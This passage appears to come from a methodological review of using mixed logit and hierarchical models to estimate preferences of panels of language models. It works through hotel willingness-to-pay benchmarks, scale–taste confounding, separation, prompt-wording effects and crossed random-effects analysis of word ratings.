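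One remedy is a mixing distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t. A normal distribution pulls an estimate towards the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean, whereas the pull of a t distribution weakens once that distance is large. With four degrees of freedom and a width of 0.3, the unusual language model's most probable value after 20 questions is about −0.48 instead of +0.39. But heavy tails weaken the pull just as much on an estimate that is extreme by chance, and ten language models are too few to determine how heavy the tails should be. It is usually easier to ask the unusual model more questions. After 2,000 questions, even the badly chosen spread distorts its estimate very little.

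### Forecasts for language models outside the panel

A forecast for a language model that has not answered any questions can use only the mixing distribution, so any error in that distribution's shape or width affects the forecast. This is true even when the data include many answers from each of the other models.

Hess and van Cranenburgh found that this problem can get worse as panels get longer. In one of their datasets, 373 people recorded between 14 and 50 trips each on a smartphone app. On the trips used for estimation, the log-likelihood of a mixed logit was 986 points higher than that of a logit with the same coefficients for everyone. But for people left out of the estimation, the mixed logit gave the mode of travel they chose an average probability of 0.739, while the plain logit gave it 0.778.

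Hess and van Cranenburgh argue that the spread of the mixing distribution has to account for both how much people differ on a single choice and how similar each person's choices are to one another. If habit makes someone's choices more alike than stable tastes would, the estimated spread widens to match, and forecasts for people outside the sample get worse. Longer panels give more weight to this similarity. When they shortened their panels, the mixed logit did better than the plain logit on single choices, but the advantage disappeared once panels reached between ten and fifteen choices per person.

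Panels of language models are far longer than that. A fixed prompt wording or a preference for the first option could, like habit, make thousands of answers alike for reasons unrelated to taste, though it is unclear how large the effect would be. Hess and van Cranenburgh's check requires only one further evaluation of the likelihood, which scores each choice as if nothing else were known about the person who made it. In all fourteen mixtures they fitted, more than 90% of the gain in fit came from the resemblance between a person's choices, which does not help to predict what a new person will choose.

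The check detects the problem but does not fix it. The mixtures clearly outperformed models without mixing when forecasts could use a person's earlier choices. Asking a new language model a few dozen questions will probably help more than refining the mixing distribution.

### Scale mistaken for values

Suppose two language models book hotels. The first has a coefficient of 2 on each point of review score and −1 on each $10 of price, and the second has 4 and −2. Both will pay $20 for an extra point, so they make the same trade-off and differ only in scale. If the better hotel scores one point higher and costs $10 more, the first model picks it 73% of the time and the second 88%. If it costs $20 more, both pick it 50% of the time.

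A mixed logit fitted to these two would give the review-score coefficient a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the price coefficient a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Taken separately, these estimates look like disagreement about both quality and price. If the mixing distribution also treats the coefficients as independent, it implies that some language models have coefficients of 4 and −1 and would pay $40 for a point, while others have 2 and −2 and would pay $10. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, warn that uncorrelated mixed logits overstate differences in relative tastes in this way. A full covariance matrix avoids these false trade-offs because it captures how the two coefficients grow and shrink together.

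Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale differences as differences in how much factors outside the model affect someone's choices, relative to the factors in it. Choices reveal only the product of scale and taste, as with κ and β in the portfolio example.

A researcher can change a language model's scale without changing its preferences. When a language model answers immediately with one token, halving the temperature doubles every coefficient. The two hotel bookers above could be the same language model at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and a mixed logit would estimate a spread in coefficients even though the preferences are identical.

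Experiments show that temperature can change the choices models make. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), temperatures below 1 inflated the market share of the leading brand of nappies, and higher temperatures made the shares more even. In the game experiments of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), higher temperatures moved open-weight models' choices towards one half, regardless of the game's equilibrium. In pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's models were almost completely deterministic at any temperature below 1.

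Running every language model at a temperature of 1 removes one source of spurious differences, but they still differ in scale. A single model's scale can also depend on the menu. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could change how strongly a language model preferred one of the original two, while its ranking of portfolios stayed fairly stable.

### Answers that never vary

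The extreme case is a language model that always gives the same answer. Suppose it picks the option with free breakfast in all 20 questions where the options differ only in that. The likelihood is P²⁰, where P = 1/(1 + exp(−β)) and β is the coefficient on free breakfast. The likelihood is 0.87 when β is 5 and 0.999 when β is 10, and it keeps rising as β grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. As Kessels and colleagues explain, the software stops at some large number determined only by its convergence rule.

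With several attributes, this happens whenever some weighted sum of them predicts every choice correctly, a condition called separation. *Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates* (2021) cites Albert and Anderson's 1984 proof that logit estimates are infinite if and only if the data are separated. Separation is common when each person answers only a few questions. Kessels and colleagues asked 448 people to choose among pay packages in 12 questions each, and fitting a model to each person's choices failed for 386 of them. Language models can produce separated data even when they answer many questions, if none of the questions are near their points of indifference.

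Separated data can still be informative about a language model's trade-offs. Suppose a model always takes the better-reviewed hotel when the extra review point costs $18 or less, and never when it costs $23 or more. The most it will pay for that point is between $18 and $23. But the data put no upper limit on the model's scale, and a fit that reports only coefficients mixes the scale with the trade-off.

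One model's extreme coefficient can distort the estimated distribution for the whole panel. Suppose nine language models have a coefficient of 1 on free breakfast, and a tenth, which always chose breakfast, has an estimated coefficient of 8. The mean is then 1.7 and the standard deviation 2.1. A normal distribution with these values implies that 21% of language models dislike free breakfast, although all ten like it.

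Kessels and colleagues recommend Firth's method, which adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This term keeps the estimates finite because information falls towards zero as choices become certain. In the breakfast example, the method gives β = ln(2n + 1) after n identical answers, which is 3.7 for 20 answers and 8.3 for 2,000. Two equally predictable language models would therefore seem to differ if one had answered more questions.

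A prior or a mixing distribution also keeps the estimate finite, but its size then depends on the analyst's assumptions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) put a lognormal prior on a scale-like parameter for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 90% of its mass between about 5.5 and 67. The prior needed recalibrating for a second task, because the same parameter value implies a different rate of choosing the best option when the menu changes. The temperature ranges also differed, up to 1.5 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Claude, which complicates comparisons between the two models.

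Token probabilities solve much of the problem when a provider reveals them. A language model that chooses breakfast with probability 0.99 will usually do so 20 times out of 20, and so will one with probability 0.9999. Their log-odds of choosing breakfast are 4.6 and 9.2, so a regression on the log-odds can distinguish them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, describes a setup that fixes the temperature at 0 and records these probabilities. Token probabilities are most useful when the model answers immediately. If it reasons in writing first, the probability of its final token depends on that reasoning and may be close to 1 in every run, even when runs reach opposite conclusions.

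### Models with a separate scale term

Several models add a scale term to try to separate consistency from taste. The simplest, the scaled multinomial logit, gives all subjects the same tastes but each subject its own scale. It fits the two hotel bookers perfectly because it assumes that everyone makes the same trade-offs.

When that assumption is wrong, the scale term absorbs differences in taste. Hess and Rose fitted this model to 17,020 choices between routes that differed in time and cost, made by 2,197 people in Denmark. The log-likelihood rose by 1,121 points over a plain logit for one extra parameter, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of differences in scale. The implied value of an hour's travel fell from 37.91 kroner to 8.65. A mixed logit with no scale term, in which time and cost sensitivities varied independently, fitted another 594 points better with one more parameter.

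A model can also let both scale and tastes vary. Hess and Rose compared a mixed logit with correlated lognormal coefficients to one with independent lognormal coefficients and a lognormal scale. The log-likelihoods were −9,326.70 and −9,326.45, a difference they attribute to simulation error, because the two are the same model written in different ways. The spread of two lognormal coefficients is described by three numbers, the two variances and the covariance of their logarithms. Taking logarithms turns the product of scale and taste into a sum, so a random scale adds the same amount to all three. A model with correlated tastes and a random scale has four parameters for these three numbers, so many combinations fit equally well.

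The widely used generalised multinomial logit usually combines a lognormal scale with independent normal tastes. With five attributes, it has one parameter for all the correlations between coefficients, whereas a full mixed logit has ten. Hess and Train argue that this parameter picks up correlation from any source, and that published claims to have separated scale from taste this way are mistaken. They make the same objection to the scale-adjusted latent-class model, which allows different scales within each class. That model could put both hotel bookers in one class with two scale levels, whereas an ordinary latent-class model would need two classes. This is simpler, but the scale term would also absorb any real differences in taste within the class.

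Suppose we add a third attribute, free breakfast, and both hotel bookers have a coefficient of 1 on it, with their other coefficients unchanged. The second booker might be twice as consistent as the first and care half as much about breakfast, or might be equally consistent and care twice as much about reviews and price. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so no amount of choice data can show which is right.

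Ratios of coefficients can be compared across language models because scale cancels out. Both language models will pay $20 for a point of review score, but the first will pay $10 for breakfast and the second $5. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) computes such ratios from a plain logit and rejects mixed logit because it studies a single language-model setting, with no population of decision-makers to average over. With a panel of language models, the analyst can compute the ratios for each one or estimate their distribution directly.

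Ratios become unstable when the price coefficient is small relative to its standard error. If an attribute's coefficient is 1 and the coefficient per dollar of price is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, willingness to pay is $10. It would be $20 if the price coefficient were one standard error weaker, and about $7 if it were one standard error stronger. At two standard errors weaker, the price coefficient would be zero and willingness to pay would be infinite. Ratios are also unstable across a population when the distribution of the price coefficient reaches zero, as in Helveston's yogurt example. Hess and Train advise using a distribution that cannot cross zero. Ratios also leave out consistency, which matters to the person whose hotel is being booked. When the better hotel costs only $10 more, the first language model fails to choose it 27% of the time, against 12% for the second.

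For the panel as a whole, Hess and Train suggest a mixed logit with full covariance if the analyst wants to allow for every source of correlation without claiming how much of it is due to scale. Hess and Rose think outside information, such as measured characteristics that predict scale, can help. Temperature is an obvious candidate for language models, although Buchanan and Foster point out that varying it within one model adds no information about that model's preferences.

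### Differences that separate fits invent

The opposite error is to avoid pooling and treat every difference between separate fits as real. Suppose ten language models all have a true coefficient of 1, and each answers 20 questions with a one-step gap. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so the highest and lowest will differ by about 1.6 on average. Testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false positives. A hierarchical model would usually estimate a spread near zero and pull the ten estimates together.

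Small samples also exaggerate real differences. *Estimating logit models with small samples* (Rainey and McCaskey, 2021) shows that maximum likelihood estimates of logit coefficients are substantially biased away from zero in such samples. For a coefficient of 1.5 and 20 one-step questions, the standard approximation puts the bias at about 0.11, so two language models at +1.5 and −1.5 would seem 3.2 apart instead of 3. Firth's method removes most of this bias without assuming anything about the population, but it does not reduce the random differences between the ten identical language models.

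Thousands of answers make both problems small but can create another kind of false confidence. If a researcher repeats the same 20 questions 100 times, the standard error for a coefficient of 1 falls to 0.05. Suppose a different set of 20 questions would have moved the estimate by 0.2, because the weighted sum of attributes only approximates how the language model responds. The estimates for two identical language models that answered different sets could then differ by 0.2, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Giving every language model the same questions removes this false difference, but the estimate they share would still depend on which 20 questions the researcher chose.

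## Choice experiments that estimate each language model separately

Most choice experiments on language models estimate each language model's preferences separately, with no pooling. A hierarchical model needs extra assumptions about how preferences vary across language models, so it is worth fitting only if it improves on separate fits or lets researchers answer a question that separate fits leave open.

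### What separate fits can establish

The largest comparison of this kind is PriceBench, for which Kireyev built 3,600 booking tasks from 179 real hotels in New York. Kireyev gave each language model every task twice, once with the options in each order, at a temperature of zero. The main estimates come from the 1,800 two-option tasks, in which 450 pairs of hotels appear four times each, with newly drawn prices and slightly altered review scores. A separate logit for each language model relates its choices to the differences between the two hotels in price, review score, star rating and other attributes. An intercept absorbs any constant preference for the first hotel.

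Price enters as a logarithm, so willingness to pay for one more point of review score depends on the price level. At $250 a night it is

WTP = 250 × β_review / |β_price|

Willingness to pay for an extra review-score point could be usefully estimated for 20 of the 28 language models. Of the others, five almost always chose the first hotel listed, and three responded too weakly to price or to review score. Among the 20, estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 (9B) to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. Studies of human bookers, converted to the same units, put the value of a point between zero and about $61. Phi-4 Mini's figure is more than four times the nightly rate, so it is better read as a sign that the model gives price little weight than as an amount it would pay.

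To measure uncertainty, Kireyev resampled the 450 pairs of hotels 500 times and refitted every logit. The 95% intervals for willingness to pay did not overlap in 148 of the 190 comparisons between two language models. If all 20 models had the same willingness to pay and equally precise estimates, we would expect about one such comparison. Most of these differences are therefore real, at least for this prompt and this set of hotels.

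Partial pooling would hardly change these estimates. The interval for GPT-5.4 runs from $94 to $121, which implies a standard error of about 6%. The range across the 20 language models suggests that a typical one differs from the middle of the group by a factor of about two. With those numbers, partial pooling would give GPT-5.4's own estimate a weight of 0.99 and move it from $107 to $108. The intervals that overlap in 42 comparisons would still overlap, and asking more questions would do more than pooling to separate them.

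Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment also gave precise estimates. All twelve language models were risk-averse, with coefficients from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Scale varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B). When one portfolio is better by the equivalent of one percentage point of return, these scales imply that Llama picks it 51% of the time and Gemma 81%. A pooled model of these twelve would have to account for the 38-fold range in scale before its other coefficients were very informative.

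Buchanan and Foster also checked their estimator against preferences they had trained into a model themselves. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B), one towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 and the other towards 0.0045. On questions held out of training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. This is good evidence that the method works when a language model follows the assumed utility formula, but weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the fine-tuning taught both versions the same formula that the estimator uses.

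Separate estimates can also show which characteristics of language models a pooled model should use as predictors. Kireyev compared the estimates for 18 language models with their scores on a public capability index. More capable models chose more consistently. The correlation between the index and how well the hotels' attributes explained a model's choices was 0.63. Willingness to pay had no detectable relation to the index. A hierarchical model could therefore use capability to predict how consistently a new language model will choose, but probably not how it will trade price against quality.

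### A reason for rejecting mixed logit, and where it applies

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* states its reason for fitting a plain logit. The researchers combined seven attributes of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel into 480 possible rooms and paired them at random to make 240 dilemmas. Llama 3.3 (70B), GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between the rooms on behalf of a user, at a temperature of zero. The researchers used four prompt conditions: no information about the user, examples of the user's past choices, a persona (a business traveller or a student on a budget), and both examples and a persona.

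The researchers fitted a separate logit to each combination of language model and prompt. They rejected mixed logit because each fit covers only one combination. They argue that variation among the answers from one combination is sampling noise rather than a sign of stable differences between agents.

The conclusion is right for a single configuration. "Sampling noise" is not quite the right name for the variation, though, because a temperature of zero leaves little randomness in the answers. As the paper also explains, the error term covers differences between dilemmas that the weighted sum of attributes leaves out. Either way, there is only one subject, so there is no variation between subjects for a mixing distribution to describe.

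The same paper's data can be used to check whether the reason still holds when the population of interest is a set of language models. The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt gave no information about the user. The first number in each cell comes from the original order of the two rooms and the second from the swapped order. The last column shows the researchers' reference values, which Lorenzo Masiero, Cindy Heo and Bing Pan estimated for human guests in 2015.

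| Attribute | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hotel club | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
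| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |

We can treat the two orders as repeated measurements of the same preference. A single language model's estimates vary between orders with a standard deviation of roughly HK$160, both for club access and for the harbour view. The averages for club access differ between language models by much more than this noise could produce, and subtracting the noise leaves a spread of about HK$450. The averages for the view have a standard deviation of HK$61, less than the roughly HK$117 that noise alone would produce, so the estimated spread between language models is zero. Llama valued the view most and GPT-4o least in the original order, and swapping the rooms reversed their positions.

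Llama still places a higher value on club access, free cancellation and the smartphone after the swap. The researchers say that stable differences between agents, such as these, would justify a mixed logit. Their reason for not using one therefore doesn't apply to the question of how language models in general value hotel rooms. But three language models are too few to estimate the shape of a mixing distribution, and even an estimate of its width would be little better than a guess.

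An analyst should estimate each prompt setting's effect directly instead of treating the settings as additional subjects drawn at random from a population. Counting each variant of the examples and personas, there are twelve settings, which give 36 combinations with the three language models. The researchers designed the settings to push choices in particular directions, so the spread across them depends mainly on how extreme the researchers made them. Three examples of a user choosing the more expensive room raised the value of club access sixfold to tenfold, depending on the language model.

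Some of the 36 combinations also have no sensible estimate to pool. With the student persona, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its price coefficient had no finite value. With the business persona, its estimated value for club access was HK$92,562 a night, although no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. The data show only that Gemini would pay more than any price difference on offer. Partial pooling would replace HK$92,562 with a more plausible number, but it would also hide that price barely affected Gemini's choices.

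Fitting each language model separately can also hide such behaviour, because researchers may leave the models that show it out of the results. The researchers also tried four smaller language models, including Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B), and dropped them because they favoured the first option, fitted poorly or appeared to prefer higher prices. Because of these exclusions and PriceBench's eight, published distributions of willingness to pay describe only language models that behave enough like buyers for the formula to work. A pooled analysis of every language model would need a separate group for those that choose by position.

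### Does abundant data make pooling unnecessary?

Buchanan and Foster (2026) make a broader argument against mixed logit in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, their slides for the 2026 meeting of the Canadian Economic Association. They note that a researcher can put many questions to each language model and recover a single risk-aversion coefficient for it, so the aggregation problem that leads researchers to use mixed logit for people is "attenuated". The argument is one sentence long, and the results tables in the slides are still placeholders. Their full paper from July 2026 fits each language model separately and does not discuss mixed logit.

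The argument is correct about individual estimates, since partial pooling would move GPT-5.4's estimate in PriceBench by only about a dollar. A company that wants to know which of five language models will spend least on hotels should ask each of the five many questions, and it has little use for a mixing distribution.

Asking each language model more questions does not help to describe a population of models, but a mixed logit may also add less to that description than it seems. Suppose the 20 usable language models in PriceBench were a random sample from some wider population, as partial pooling would assume. The chance that a twenty-first falls between the lowest and highest of them is then 19/21, or about 90%. The separate estimates therefore already give a forecast range of roughly $68 to $1,071 without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a lognormal mixing distribution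 would give much the same range. With six language models, the chance that the next one falls between the lowest and highest is only 5/7, or 71%, so a researcher who wants a 90% range has to assume a shape.

The argument also depends on how many parameters are estimated for each language model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies games in which individual and group interests conflict, such as one where players draw on a common resource. Utility depends on the player's own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the state of the environment. The language models are instructed, through personas with 24 different profiles, to prioritize these outcomes differently.

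Choices in such games depend on the future as well as the present. In the model of Abels and colleagues, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δV(s′)]

where ΔU is the immediate change in utility, V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 the player considers only the immediate result. A further parameter gives the probability that the player plans one step ahead on a particular decision. Others cover decision precision (the counterpart of scale), the tendency to repeat the last action, and lapses, which are occasional choices that have nothing to do with the values of the actions.

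Lapses need their own parameter. Suppose a language model picks the better of two options 98% of the time, whether the utility gap is 4 or 8. A logit without lapses needs a scale of 0.97 to fit the smaller gap and 0.49 to fit the larger one. A lapse rate of 4%, with lapses split evenly between the options, fits both if the language model otherwise always chooses the better option. Without that parameter, a few random answers to easy questions would make the language model look less consistent on every question.

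Estimating these parameters together predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning did. But different parameter values can explain the same choices. Abels and colleagues note that apparent selfishness may come from limited planning, and that cooperation may reflect a wrong belief about the other player rather than concern for them. More rounds of the same game will not always separate these explanations. One language model needs 72 sets of parameters if every persona has its own set in each of the three games.

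Pooling could help here even with plenty of data. A language model's planning and lapses plausibly stay much the same whichever persona it adopts, while its priorities change. If so, an analyst could estimate the planning and lapse parameters from all 24 personas together and let only the weights on outcomes differ. But if a persona also changes how carefully the language model plans, this approach would mistake real differences in planning for differences in priorities. Comparing predictions of held-out choices with and without the shared parameters would show whether sharing them makes the predictions worse.

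Abels and colleagues also gave the same language models 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences. The preferences estimated from those tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although models fitted to one game retained some predictive value in the others. A large question set can therefore produce a very small standard error for one task, but this is little evidence of how far the estimate applies elsewhere.

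### Wording effects that look like differences between language models

Prompt wording creates the same problem within a single task. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment on the seven open-weight models with two other prompts. A compact version listed the numbers with almost no framing, and a neutral version swapped a few words, such as "select" for "choose". All three prompts used the same portfolios.

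| Language model | Scale, original wording | Risk aversion, original | Risk aversion, compact | Risk aversion, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
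| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

With the original wording, Ministral is the most risk-averse of the seven models and about two and a half times as averse as Gemma 4. With either of the other wordings, it is slightly less averse than Gemma 4. The change in wording also moves Llama 3.1 (8B) from second most risk-averse to nearly indifferent to risk. The reported standard errors are all 0.0004 or less, so they don't reflect changes this large.

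Across the table, a language model's risk aversion varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.0024. Averaging over three wordings should reduce that noise to 0.0014, which is also the standard deviation of the seven models' averages. Wording can therefore account for all the apparent variation between language models. Removing the average effect of each wording first leaves a spread of about 0.0006, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only seven language models. A researcher who used only the original prompt would have reported a spread of 0.0032.

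Most of this instability comes from the two language models with the smallest scales, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral, because scale is the denominator of the risk-aversion ratio. Without them, the standard deviation is about 0.0012 between language models and 0.0009 between wordings. A hierarchical model that assumed equal wording noise for all seven language models would estimate no spread between them and pull their estimates towards a common value. This would hide a difference that looks real, since Gemma 2 was more risk-averse than Qwen 3 (8B) in all three versions. The hierarchical model should therefore allow the wording variance to differ between language models, or at least to depend on scale.

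Changing the questions mattered much less. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their chosen portfolio pairs with randomly drawn ones, risk aversion changed by at most 0.0005 in six of the seven models and by 0.0014 in Ministral. Scale rose in all seven, by 7% to 47%. Estimates for a panel can therefore be precise and come from well-designed questions, yet still depend heavily on one sentence of instructions.

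Kireyev tested four changes to the hotel prompt on six language models. Willingness to pay for a review point at $250 a night changed as follows. A dash marks an unavailable estimate.

| Language model | Original | Structured records | Price listed first | Value-conscious client | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
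| Gemma 3 (27B) | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | – | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

With the original prompt for both models, GPT-5.4 Nano's estimate is more than twice GPT-5.4 Mini's. If a researcher instead queried Mini through an application that described a value-conscious client, and Nano through the original prompt, the estimates would be $427 for Mini and $462 for Nano, and the models would look almost identical. The reverse error is just as easy to make, because changing only the client would make two copies of Gemma 2 look like different language models with a threefold difference in taste.

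Giving every language model the same prompt removes the part of a wording effect that all of them share. The ranking by willingness to pay then stays fairly stable. Its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.89 for the two layout changes and the client description, and 0.70 when the language models reasoned first. However, Kireyev picked these six language models to cover the whole range of willingness to pay, so their order is easier to preserve than that of 20 language models, many of which have similar willingness to pay.

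Language models can react differently to the same prompt. The client description tripled Gemma 2's willingness to pay but raised Phi-4 Mini's by only 4%. It also reduced the ratio of the highest to the lowest willingness to pay among the six models from about 15 to 7. The prompt can therefore affect the spread that a mixed logit estimates across language models as much as it affects the mean.

Changing how the options are described has similar effects. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, the original prompt mentioned that club access came with breakfast and evening cocktails. Leaving this out roughly halved the value of access for all three language models. The researchers also lengthened the description of the harbour view, adding sunsets and the boats of famous people. GPT-4o and Gemini had valued the view almost equally, at around HK$250 when averaged over both orders.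 The longer text nearly doubled Gemini's figure and more than quadrupled GPT-4o's. Some increase is reasonable because the new text describes a better view, but that does not explain why GPT-4o's figure rose so much more.

To separate these effects, a researcher has to give every language model several wordings. With 20 language models and five wordings, the researcher can do this without a mixed logit by fitting 100 separate logits, each on plenty of data, and then dividing the variation in willingness to pay into parts due to the language model, the wording and the interaction between the two. A single hierarchical model does the same in one step, and is better when some of the 100 combinations have few answers or produce no finite estimate.

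## Rating and questionnaire studies that pool across models

Researchers have divided the variation in ratings and questionnaire answers into parts due to the question, the language model and the combination of the two. These studies are the nearest evidence on pooling, because no published study appears to fit a mixed logit, or any other hierarchical choice model, to a panel of distinct language models. Choice experiments usually use a plain logit, as *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) did for language models' decisions about immigrants. Ratings give little direct evidence about trade-offs such as price against quality, but researchers can use them to measure how much of an apparent difference between language models comes from habits of answering.

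### Word ratings in four parts

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight language models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales. The scales come from psycholinguistic norms, which are published sets of people's average ratings of words. Five concern how strongly people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste or smell, and two concern the age at which people learn the word. The other seven are arousal, valence (how positive or negative a word is), concreteness, humour, social relevance, morality, and association with masculinity or femininity. Each model rated every word on every scale five times, each time in a new conversation at a temperature of 1, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

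For each scale, Kriegmair and Wulff fitted a model with crossed random effects. If language model j rates word i for the kth time, its rating is

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Here μ is the overall mean, and τ_i is the consensus about word i, or how far the language models together rate it above or below that mean. The bias β_j is language model j's tendency to rate every word high or low (an offset here, not a coefficient). The idiosyncrasy ι_ij is the remaining deviation specific to that language model and word, and ε_ijk is noise that varies between repetitions. The last four terms each follow a normal distribution with mean zero and an estimated variance, so this is a form of partial pooling.

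Suppose two language models rate how closely "church" and "hammer" relate to morality on a scale from 1 to 7. Over many repetitions, the first gives average ratings of 6 and 2, and the second gives 7 and 5. The overall mean is 5, with "church" 1.5 above it and "hammer" 1.5 below. The first language model's ratings average 4 and the second's average 6, so their biases are −1 and +1. Consensus and bias alone predict 5.5 and 2.5 for the first language model, and 7.5 and 4.5 for the second. Each rating differs from its prediction by an idiosyncrasy of half a point, because the first language model separates the two words more sharply than the second does.

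On average across the scales, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance in ratings and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Bias and noise together made up the other 51%. Idiosyncrasy's share ranged from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender association.

Each language model rated each word more than once, which makes it possible to distinguish idiosyncrasy from noise. Kriegmair and Wulff also generated 100 artificial datasets per scale with no idiosyncrasy and fitted the same statistical model to each. In these fits, idiosyncrasy accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance, so noise cannot explain the share found in the real data.

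With only five ratings per word, shrinkage matters. If the remaining 51% were all noise, averaging five ratings would cut it to about 10%, and shrinkage would reduce the estimated idiosyncrasy for one word to 16.9/(16.9 + 10.2), or 62%, of its raw size. The reduction would be smaller if some of the 51% were bias.

### The counterpart of a random coefficient

The idiosyncratic part of a rating corresponds to a random coefficient in a choice model. In the table, x_i stands for the differences in attributes between the two options in question i, b for the average coefficients, and u_j for language model j's deviations from those averages.

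| Part of a rating | Counterpart in a mixed logit |
|---|---|
| Overall mean, μ | Average pull towards the first option |
| Consensus, τ_i | Average coefficients times attributes, b·x_i |
| Bias, β_j | One language model's extra pull towards the first option |
| Idiosyncrasy, ι_ij | Departures in coefficients times attributes, u_j·x_i |
| Noise, ε_ijk | Logit noise |

The crossed model and the mixed logit both describe how a language model departs from the others, but in very different detail. The crossed model has a separate departure for each pair of word and language model, more than a million per scale. A mixed logit has one departure per attribute for each language model, and computes everything else from those. If a language model gives free breakfast more weight than the others do, the mixed logit records this as one number. A crossed model would record a separate departure for every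 question that involves breakfast, and could not predict the answer to a new one.

This simplification works only if the analyst has chosen the right attributes. To check, the analyst can add a residual term to the mixed logit for each combination of question and language model. If the questions have been repeated and the variance of these terms is large, the language models differ in ways that the listed attributes do not describe.

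Differences in scale also have a counterpart in ratings, and the crossed model has no term for them. A language model that uses the ends of a rating scale more than others do will rate high-rated words higher than the consensus and low-rated words lower. The bias term can't absorb this pattern because it shifts all of a language model's ratings in the same direction, so the pattern is counted as idiosyncrasy. This alone could explain the half-point differences for "church" and "hammer."

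Stretching probably explains only part of the 16.9%. If the amount of stretch varied across language models with a standard deviation of 0.3, stretching would add 0.3² × 32.1, or about 3 percentage points. To produce the whole 16.9%, the standard deviation would have to be 0.73, which would mean that some language models barely used the scale.

A second check by Kriegmair and Wulff supports the same conclusion. They predicted each language model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from its idiosyncrasies on the other 13, then repeated the prediction using other models' idiosyncrasies. A model's own idiosyncrasies explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as those of other models. If the models differed only in how much they scaled a common consensus, all the models' idiosyncrasies would contain roughly the same information, and the ratio would be close to 1.

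### What word ratings leave out about values

A stable, coherent pattern of idiosyncrasies may have nothing to do with values. A language model that takes "crane" to mean the bird, when others take it to mean the machine, will give the word unusual ratings for sound, humour and perhaps the age at which children learn it. Each scale also had only one prompt wording, so any consistent effect of that wording on a particular model's ratings also counts as idiosyncrasy.

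For the morality scale, the language models rated how strongly they connected each word with the morals and rules that guide their own behaviour. "Theft" and "honesty" could both get a 7, so the scale doesn't measure values, although its name comes closest to them. A coefficient in a choice model measures how much honesty a language model would give up for kindness, and even a rating of how good honesty is would not show that. Of the 14 scales, valence is the nearest to approval and disapproval, and it had the least idiosyncrasy. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences they found would persist when words appear in context, or would predict behaviour.

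Kriegmair and Wulff found substantial bias in the morality ratings, but "bias" may be the wrong label. A language model that gives high ratings throughout may agree readily with any statement, or it may really connect more words with morality. Both tendencies raise the same ratings, so collecting ratings for more words will not separate them. The valence ratings are partly protected from this problem. The language models rated how positive and how negative each word was in separate prompts, and the score is the difference, so a habit of giving high numbers cancels out.

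### Forward and reverse questions

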